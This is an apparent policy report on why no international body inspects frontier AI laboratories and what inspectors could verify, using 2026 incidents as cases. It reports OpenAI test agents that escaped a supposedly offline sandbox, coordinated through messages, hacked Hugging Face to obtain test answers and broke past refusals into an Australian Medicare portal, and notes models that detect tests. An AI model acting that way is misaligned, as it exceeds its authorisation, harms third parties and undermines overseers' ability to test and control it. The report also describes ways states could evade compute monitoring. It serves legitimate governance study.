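The two treaties have, or may soon have, international legal force, but neither gives inspectors access. The EU does have access, though it has no authority beyond its own jurisdiction. If four more signatories ratify the Council of Europe's convention, it will start to bind governments, but it still won't give inspectors access. The parties could add that by amendment, which would take effect only after all of them accept it.

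## Why no forum obtained inspectors, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' computers. The two best-documented cases involve the American platform Hugging Face and an Australian government website. In both cases, outsiders had good reason to want access to OpenAI's records, but no treaty gave it to them.

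### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was giving several models a difficult hacking test, with reduced safeguards and supposedly no internet access. Agents got onto the internet, left messages for one another on an internal system and attacked Hugging Face in search of the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

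Signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. One OpenAI team noticed such behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a related breakdown on 5 July did not understand its significance. They had the damaged system rebuilt and resumed the tests. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

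Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, which its staff linked to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk OpenAI gave in August that the company discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

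OpenAI then chose its outside investigators. It asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened that week, so the choice was not arbitrary. But it left out May and June, when the company failed to act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. It also left out most of a second intrusion, into OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July. Investigators with their own right of access could have asked why the team's observation in May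 never reached the people who restarted the tests.

Inspectors might not have prevented the attack. A team that visited once a year would probably have missed something that lasted five days, and pre-release tests would not have covered a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Inspectors would have helped afterwards, when someone other than OpenAI could have decided which weeks to examine.

### Eighty-three days before a warning

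Early on 19 June, Australian time, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one official website and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it got around the blocks and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of old training and test runs that it began because of Hugging Face. It did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and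 took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September. Australia is a founding member of the international network of AI institutes, but its institute heard about the incident from other Australian officials.

Australians learned of the incident after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke in New York on 23 September. Five days earlier, a Services Australia official had written that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Governments may want to control the news too, so a duty to notify them does not guarantee that the public will hear about an incident.

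| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Who noticed it | Hugging Face's security team | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
| When OpenAI knew of its role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Who investigated | Both companies, plus three organisations that OpenAI invited | OpenAI on its own systems, Australian agencies on theirs |

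OpenAI informed Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection, but took at least 29 days to inform Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and apologised for the delay. Hugging Face had already made the attack on it public, but in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The company had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

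### What Australia could not demand

Australian analysts could compare the portal's logs with OpenAI's account, but they could not require the company to hand over its records of the agent's reasoning, let them test the model or make its engineers available for interview. OpenAI did offer a briefing and supporting evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for five days later.

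Police could have asked the American authorities for evidence under the two countries' legal assistance treaty, but such a request applies to criminal cases and gives no right of entry. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent broke no current Australian law. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that the decision to notify was theirs, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty.

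Albanese announced on 10 November that Australia would introduce a reporting deadline. He also promised a regulator that could evaluate models and impose large penalties, with legislation due in 2027. A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the 83-day delay, because OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for up to 54 of those days.

Finding such cases is also a large job. In the week before Kwon's appearance, OpenAI said it was using its own models and about 7,000 specialised chips to search roughly 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Visiting inspectors could not repeat that search, but they could check how the company conducted it, choose their own samples and ask what it had left out.

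### What Washington and Beijing say

The United States objects to much more than inspection. The Center on International Cooperation quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as telling the Security Council in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", his government's preferred name for AI). In September he was reluctant to add safeguards at home because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

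The Trump administration objects to an international body with authority over American companies, but it is not indifferent to safety. Trump has said of the technology that "we have to be careful", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for better emergency response and cooperation across borders. President Xi Jinping told Trump on 19 November that their countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation says the two powers answered the Council "from opposite positions". They did differ on the UN's role, but that does not mean they disagree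 about admitting inspectors to their own laboratories.

China has voted to affirm the UN's central role and founded its own organisation in Shanghai, but neither step gives foreign officials any right to examine DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. China commits itself to little by supporting the UN while the UN's AI bodies can only discuss and publish. President Johnson showed much more willingness in 1967, when he offered to open civilian American nuclear plants to inspection. Neither the United States nor China is known to have made a comparable offer for AI.

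### The incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent expected it to cover testing and human control as well as incident warnings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary mentioned AI's risks and benefits but did not list those subjects.

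As of 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because an accident can look like an attack. If an American agent entered a Chinese power company's network during a test, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it.

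In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Triolo also points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington could warn Beijing only about incidents that a company chose to disclose or American agencies discovered.

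The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first session of the dialogue in September, and the two sides set the next one for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their meeting was not part of the dialogue.

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The pledge does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

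The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. But a government that receives a warning has no right to check it, and no other country, including Australia, is part of the arrangement.

### Six explanations for the missing inspectors

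Trump's position cannot explain why the early forums obtained no inspectors, though refusal by the leading powers is the obvious explanation. Joe Biden was president during the Bletchley and Seoul summits. His government created an AI institute and signed the Council of Europe's convention, yet none of the resulting texts gave anyone a right of inspection. Governments were still working out what the risks were, and the UN's advisers decided in 2024 not to recommend an agency at that stage. The United States made its refusal explicit only later.

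It also does not explain why more willing governments have not started inspections among themselves. Canada and France, which both signed the Paris Call, could let each other's experts examine Cohere and Mistral AI without asking the United States. One likely reason they have not is that inspections would burden these two smaller developers but not their strongest competitors.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than for most chemical plants, because someone who copies a model's weights has most of what they need to run it, while a chemist who sees a reactor still has to build one. But much useful work does not require a copy of the weights. British testers use models over a remote connection, and METR and Redwood Research produced their analysis without OpenAI publishing the model.

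The nationality of the inspectors may matter more. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese organisations' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. A government that worries about remote access to chips is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into the data centres themselves. Nuclear safeguards partly address this problem by letting a state reject individual inspectors.

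Military secrecy is a harder problem. To check the Shenzhen pledge, an inspector might have to see how commanders receive and approve a recommendation to attack, a process that armies guard closely. The UN's scientific panel, the Council of Europe's convention and the Shanghai organisation all exclude military AI. A civilian inspectorate could also exclude it, as nuclear safeguards do with submarine reactors, but governments would then be tempted to call a data centre military whenever they wanted to keep inspectors out.

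The Medicare breach illustrates the difficulty of deciding what inspectors should measure. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Services Australia rated the impact as "low", while Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable". Both judgments are defensible, since the files were not very sensitive but the agent had ignored a refusal and broken into a government system. Whether an inspector took the case seriously could therefore depend on whether they measured damage or disobedience.

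Governments never agreed on the risk thresholds they had planned in Seoul, but the EU gave its AI Office compulsory access, using training compute as a rough guide. The parties to the nuclear treaty also accepted safeguards before a committee settled the detailed rules.

AI changes faster than treaties do, as the jump in scores on the British institute's hacking exercises showed. A treaty with a fixed list of dangerous abilities could be out of date before it took effect. Negotiators in other fields have dealt with this problem by putting lasting duties in the treaty and making the technical limits easier to change. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without another round of ratifications.

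Slow negotiation also cannot explain the lack of inspectors, because governments have not opened formal talks on inspecting AI laboratories. Three years have passed since Bletchley, about as long as governments took to agree the nuclear treaty.

When a forum decides by consensus, its least willing member limits what it can agree, and summit hosts who want every major power to sign face similar pressure. But states can negotiate outside these forums, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines. The need for consensus had prevented a ban in UN talks, so in October 1996 Canada invited governments to write one separately. They signed it in Ottawa fourteen months later, without the United States, China or Russia. An AI treaty made this way would probably lack at least two of those three. Without the United States and China, its inspectors could have access to members' laboratories but not to OpenAI's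 or DeepSeek's.

The last explanation is that companies, not states, build frontier AI. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because private companies also own many of the chemical plants and nuclear reactors that international inspectors visit. Governments passed laws requiring those companies to admit inspectors, and they could do the same for AI developers. The difference for now is that governments often know little about what happens inside AI laboratories. Australia has decided to change that through domestic law, and the United States could do so too without accepting foreign inspectors.

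### The argument that inspection would come too early

Some objections to inspection would apply even if governments were willing. The first is that inspectors might give false comfort. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour during a visit may not last. Critics raised a similar objection to the biological weapons protocol. The objection is a good reason not to let inspectors certify a model as safe, but a weaker reason to deny them the records of past accidents.

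Another objection is that inspection would slow the more careful developers and help their rivals. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best American defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers already use. But a lead does not protect against accidents in the leading laboratory, and OpenAI's agents caused both of these break-ins. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the race is "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". That is true of the companies together, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind. The objection is therefore strong against inspecting only American developers, but much weaker against a treaty that also covers Chinese ones.

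Inspection could also make companies less open. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on an embarrassing failure, and lawyers might have advised it to write less if any sentence could have led to a penalty. Aviation regulators have long had this problem. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to NASA's confidential programme can usually avoid a penalty. The Australian review after the Medicare breach recommended mandatory reporting, and companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection.

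An inspectorate would also be an attractive target for spies, especially if it kept a file on every laboratory's weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors sometimes read sensitive designs on the owner's premises and leave them there. Doing the same for AI would reduce this risk, but an inspector could still memorise a valuable training method.

The most persuasive argument for waiting is that governments have not yet tried simpler measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, protecting employees who raise concerns and giving national regulators access to laboratories. These steps would probably have brought the Medicare warning weeks earlier. They would also train the officials an international body would need, people who know what to look for. But national regulators take years to build, and a foreign government would still depend on what the developer's home state chose to pass on.

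### Which obstacles could be removed

Refusal by the United States or China is enough to keep inspectors out of that country's laboratories. Even if engineers could protect model weights perfectly and every government agreed on what to measure, international inspectors still could not enter OpenAI's offices until the United States consented. No other explanation is sufficient by itself, because governments can legislate for companies, leave a forum that works by consensus, and write a treaty whose technical rules are easy to update.

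Europe's rules show that concerns about secrecy and measurement need not prevent compulsory access within one jurisdiction. Between rival states, these concerns are a greater obstacle because they give a hesitant government respectable reasons to refuse. The American delegation cited both in opposing the biological weapons protocol. Better technical methods could weaken those reasons but could not remove the military exemption, which is a political choice.

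A state that refuses inspections may later accept them. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to short-notice chemical weapons inspections within three years, though negotiators then needed five more to agree on how much inspectors could see.

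## What inspectors of frontier AI could check: proposals from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have worked on what inspectors should measure if the United States and China ever let them into AI laboratories. Their designs are now fairly detailed, and many borrow from nuclear safeguards, but engineers have built and tested little of the equipment.

### The "IAEA for AI"

The best-known early proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Sam Altman and two colleagues. They argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for systems far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this practical. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily,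 and individual countries could enforce it later. When OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face three years after the post, outside investigators lacked the kind of access it had proposed.

Later proposals range from very weak to very strong. In July 2026 Accascina, a former UN development official, proposed a small UN unit to evaluate models. The unit would start by inviting companies to extend to it their existing voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes. It could open quickly, but any company could refuse to be evaluated. A much stronger proposal, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban large training runs, send inspectors into data centres and make owners switch off chips whose use nobody could check.

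Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he opposed global control of AI. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI agency like the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

Accascina answers that nuclear inspection also looked politically impossible in 1953, when two rival powers held most of the capability. But the IAEA's first inspectors mainly checked projects the agency had assisted, and safeguards never covered the superpowers' weapons plants. AI inspectors would have to start in the two countries where nuclear safeguards were least strict.

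The technical comparison works best for chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they run for longer in a different arrangement. Similarly, the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are also hard to make, and only a few factories produce them.

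The nuclear comparison fails for the models themselves. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, which summarises an essay in the journal Foreign Affairs, notes that people can copy, transfer and adapt a model, whereas inspectors can account for nuclear material. AI also has uses in almost every industry. Even more important for a treaty, the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year.

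Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents one at a time, which is more useful than arguing about whether AI resembles uranium. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted an IAEA framework into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that:

1. the developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims
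2. those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the rules
3. known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what their owners declared
4. nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips

Anyone trying to cheat will exploit whatever inspectors check least well. Careful checks of declared data centres achieve little if nobody looks for undeclared ones. The IAEA learned a similar lesson in Iraq, where it inspected declared nuclear material but missed a secret weapons programme.

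### Registering the chips

A register of chips would help with the last two tasks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how it might work. Each advanced AI chip would carry a unique identifier. States would report the locations of the chips, and of the machines that make them, to an international organisation. Owners could keep chips only in declared places, such as factories, stores and data centres, except while moving them. Inspectors would visit these places, read the identifiers and compare them with the register.

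Inspectors could visit chip factories to check the total number of chips produced. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that they could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

A register of AI chips can reveal that chips are missing or that an owner has secretly resold them, but it cannot show what they have computed. It would also initially omit many chips, because manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands by 2023 and have sold many more since. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists tracking these existing chips among the tasks that governments must start early.

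Gaming chips are another gap. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Including them would extend the register to a great many private computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of hardware checks, leaves gaming chips for later research.

Serial numbers and customs records already exist, so governments could start a basic chip register soon. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, promised to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But these countries' records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips if China succeeds in making its own. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that month that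 Chinese buyers were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they could get under licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A full register would therefore need Chinese factories to take part. Chips that report their own location would make cheating harder, but they need new hardware, and a capable state might fake the signal.

### How large a forbidden training run would be

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model may create serious risks. Its chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100. They spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

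chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 45 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes.

Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. The next table assumes that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of three each year and that the chips stay the same.

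| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 0.6 MW |

After two years, a developer could do the work with even fewer chips, about 900, by running them for a full year. The threefold rate is an assumption, but a slower rate would only delay the problem.

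A treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations would no longer cover an equally capable model after one year. After a little over two years, the training run for such a model would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and in this example the run would need about 1,200 chips in the third year.

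The alternative is to watch only the frontier and accept that today's worrying abilities will spread to developers whom nobody inspects. This is more practical and still gives governments two or three years to prepare, for example by fixing the software weaknesses that a new model can exploit. But it only delays the spread of a dangerous ability, and a model below the limit on operations may still be unsafe. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that reduce risk as a separate, unsolved problem.

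### Looking from outside

Governments can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues describe several ways to do this and how a state might evade them.

| Method | What it can detect | How a state could evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including infrared | Buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water | The IAEA already uses satellite images |
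| Power monitoring | Large, steady demand and, roughly, the number of operations | Put the data centre inside a power plant | Meters exist, but there is little research on linking readings to AI training |
| Customs records | Unusual imports of chips and equipment | Make chips at home or use older ones | The United States already monitors chip exports |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies | Banks already report suspicious payments |

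Analysts could reasonably expect to detect a 45-megawatt site with these methods, especially by combining them. A 5-megawatt site is much harder to pick out, because a large hospital or factory can use as much power. Even at a known data centre, analysts cannot tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by electricity use alone, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

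With the owner's cooperation, inspectors could put sensors inside a data centre, estimate from its power use how much computing it did, and compare that with what the owner declared. Nuclear inspectors make a similar calculation of material unaccounted for, and measurement error is a problem for both. If a data centre has 320,000 chips and inspectors can estimate their use only to within 10 per cent, the margin of error is 32,000 chips, which is enough to hide an entire training run.

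### Reconstructing a training run

Shavit's proposal from 2023 is an early and influential attempt to find out what the chips have done. It relies on a model's weights, which change throughout training. A particular set of weights is almost impossible to obtain without going through the training that produced it, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The check would work as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the weights the chip is holding and computes a short code from them. The developer keeps the copy, and inspectors can later read the code.
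2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the codes and look for signs of tampering. A developer that did not want visitors could send the chips to a neutral site.
4. The developer matches each code to a transcript, and the two sides check that the training it describes would have produced those weights.
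5. Inspectors use the transcript to find out whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too many operations or forbidden data.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. A simplified form of Shavit's formula gives the number they need:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × s)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the country's chips used in it, and s is the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one copy. If chips save a copy every ten days on average, s is about 95 per cent over a month. If a country with a million chips used 32,000 of them to continue a run that had already passed the limit, inspectors would need to examine about 75 chips that month for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. If the run used 3,600 chips, they would need to examine nearly 700.

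Shavit assumed a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To catch a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end, again with 90 per cent probability, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 he counts at the IAEA in 2021. They would check only chips, not laboratories, and more inspectors would be needed as the world's stock of chips grew. Catching smaller runs would require far more inspections. For a run the size of GPT-3, the OpenAI model from 2020, his table gives 2.4 million H100 inspections a year.

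Sampling is easier than checking the transcripts. Inspectors cannot repeat a whole run to check a transcript, because that would take as much computing as the original, and the result might still differ slightly. They would have to test parts of it and allow for small differences, which a cheating developer might exploit. Developers would also refuse to show inspectors their data. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, so he would exempt some chips from the logging. But a country that exempted 4 per cent of a million chips would have 40,000 available for a forbidden run.

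### Devices outside the chip

Shavit's method needs secure logging software on every chip, and a state with unlimited time and physical access might defeat it. Later researchers have therefore also considered devices separate from the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, which record the data that chips exchange, and sensors that measure power use. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design, build and install some such devices after only several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take years to spread, and nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

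To protect secrets, the devices could use cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code calculated from data. It does not reveal the data, but if the developer later substituted different data, the code would not match. The developer would hand over the codes and keep the data. Later it would take the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and guard. Computers there would confirm the match and run the inspectors' tests, and only the results would leave the building.

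*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, even if the two sides have no processor that both trust. Inspectors could use these records as evidence in later checks, but the records would not help them find undeclared chips.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also see plausible solutions to the problems they identified, though they expect cheats could get around both the chip features and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress. Both forecasts depend on funding and on having skilled attackers try to break the equipment. A government that wanted these checks in a treaty would have to start funding that work before it knew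 whether a rival would sign.

### Inference, distributed training and copied weights

A treaty might also restrict inference, the running of a model after training. Inference uses many of the same chips as training, but they usually need to exchange less data. The 2025 draft treaty would therefore limit the connections between chips, so that a data centre could be used to answer users' questions but not to train a large model. The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear, because developers now also train models on large numbers of model-generated answers. Small-scale inference is even harder to check, because a few chips running a hacking agent would use less power than the margin of error of a large data centre's power meter.

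Distributed training spreads one run over several sites. In the example above, a developer could divide the 32,000 chips among 32 sites that each use only 1.4 megawatts. Harack and colleagues would extend inspections to small data centres because they assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. Network records could reveal traffic between declared sites, but not between sites that inspectors don't know about. That limit makes the chip register more important, because the developer still needs the same total number of chips.

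Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, and chip inspectors could not detect the copying. Shavit notes that people can run such copies on consumer hardware, and he rejects the surveillance of personal computers that would be needed to stop them. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem, because stealing plutonium reduces the amount left behind. AI inspectors can check how well a laboratory guards its weights, but they cannot recover a stolen or published model.

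Governments could also try to slow the fall in compute requirements by restricting research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but acknowledges that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. Researchers can develop ideas with few or no chips, so strict enforcement would be much more intrusive than counting hardware.

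### Checking safety practice inside a laboratory

Inspectors checking a limit on training mainly need to know how much computing a developer did, but to check its safety practice they need to know how it tests its models, restrains its agents and responds to warnings. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during a planned OpenAI test on chips that the company could have declared. A complete chip register and accurate power meters would probably have shown nothing unusual. The useful evidence was in the agents' messages, the monitoring alerts and the decision to restart the tests.

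Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors visit developers to review code, check whether staff have carried out the required evaluations and safeguards, and interview key people. Such visits could reveal tests the company skipped or warnings its managers ignored. But employees can change or hide software quickly, and a company might move forbidden work to an organisation not registered as a developer. Experts already know how to do much of this work, but governments have not agreed on the standards inspectors should apply.

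Inspectors would also need to see what an AI agent did, step by step. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that companies should have to share full records of their agents' actions, according to Xinhua. Such records can contain customers' data and trade secrets, so companies would probably rather let inspectors read them on site than release them publicly.

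Examining a model on site requires more access than the remote questioning that outside testers usually do. With the model's weights and training data, inspectors could also search the data for dangerous material or compare the model they are testing with the one the company sells. The tests may need to stay secret, because questions about biological weapons can contain dangerous knowledge and a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

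*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Each side could inspect the code before it ran, and the computers then processed private data from more than one organisation without revealing any organisation's data to the others. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that protects data during processing. Harack thinks companies and institutes could use the method at scale now for commercial models, but he would not trust it to protect state secrets from American or Chinese hackers. The method also does not solve the problem of models that behave well because they detect a test, and it cannot reveal a model that the company has kept hidden.

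Interviews and whistleblowers can help with both kinds of inspection and need no new technology. An engineer may know about an undeclared training run or a safety test that managers cancelled. Wasil and colleagues point to the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In a case against the bank Merrill Lynch, three informants shared $83 million. A government might stop employees from contacting inspectors, so inspectors could interview staff regularly and in person. Interviewing everyone would also make a person who reports a problem less conspicuous.

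How well evidence from staff works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A commercial laboratory would struggle to keep thousands of employees quiet, but a small military team might manage it. Harack and colleagues therefore consider such evidence too unreliable to support a treaty by itself, although it could be available long before the new devices.

Inspectors would need considerable technical skill, which governments are short of. The main American testing body has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. In China, many of the most skilled experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models, let alone read their internal logs.

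## What a neutral body with hard membership conditions would add

Skilled inspectors with good equipment would still need a legal right to use it. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, but it works for the EU, so officials in Beijing or Nairobi have little reason to rely on its findings. The UN's scientific panel writes for every government but cannot obtain internal records from developers. No existing arrangement combines a standing right of access for states, findings they can all trust and a consequence for refusal that is known in advance.

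Access rights and penalties usually come from membership conditions, the duties a state must meet to join an organisation and keep its benefits. Trust in the organisation's findings depends more on its neutrality, meaning that no single power controls its headquarters, staff, money, votes or data.

### Why states accept conditions

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT) ties inspection to trade. Members may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material, and in return the treaty promises members the fullest possible exchange of civilian technology. Suppliers later weakened this bargain by making an exception for India, which never joined and in 1974 tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. In 2008 the main supplier countries, at American urging, agreed to sell India civilian technology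 in return for inspections of its civilian plants only. India thus obtained much of what other states had accepted full safeguards to get.

The Chemical Weapons Convention barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from April 2000, three years after it took effect. One of these chemicals is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied for the treaty even though inspectors would visit its plants. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. All but four states are now members.

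Under the Montreal Protocol, members had to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it already followed the rules. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a shared fund. Every UN member state eventually joined, but the trade rules were not the only reason, because chemical companies had also developed substitutes by then.

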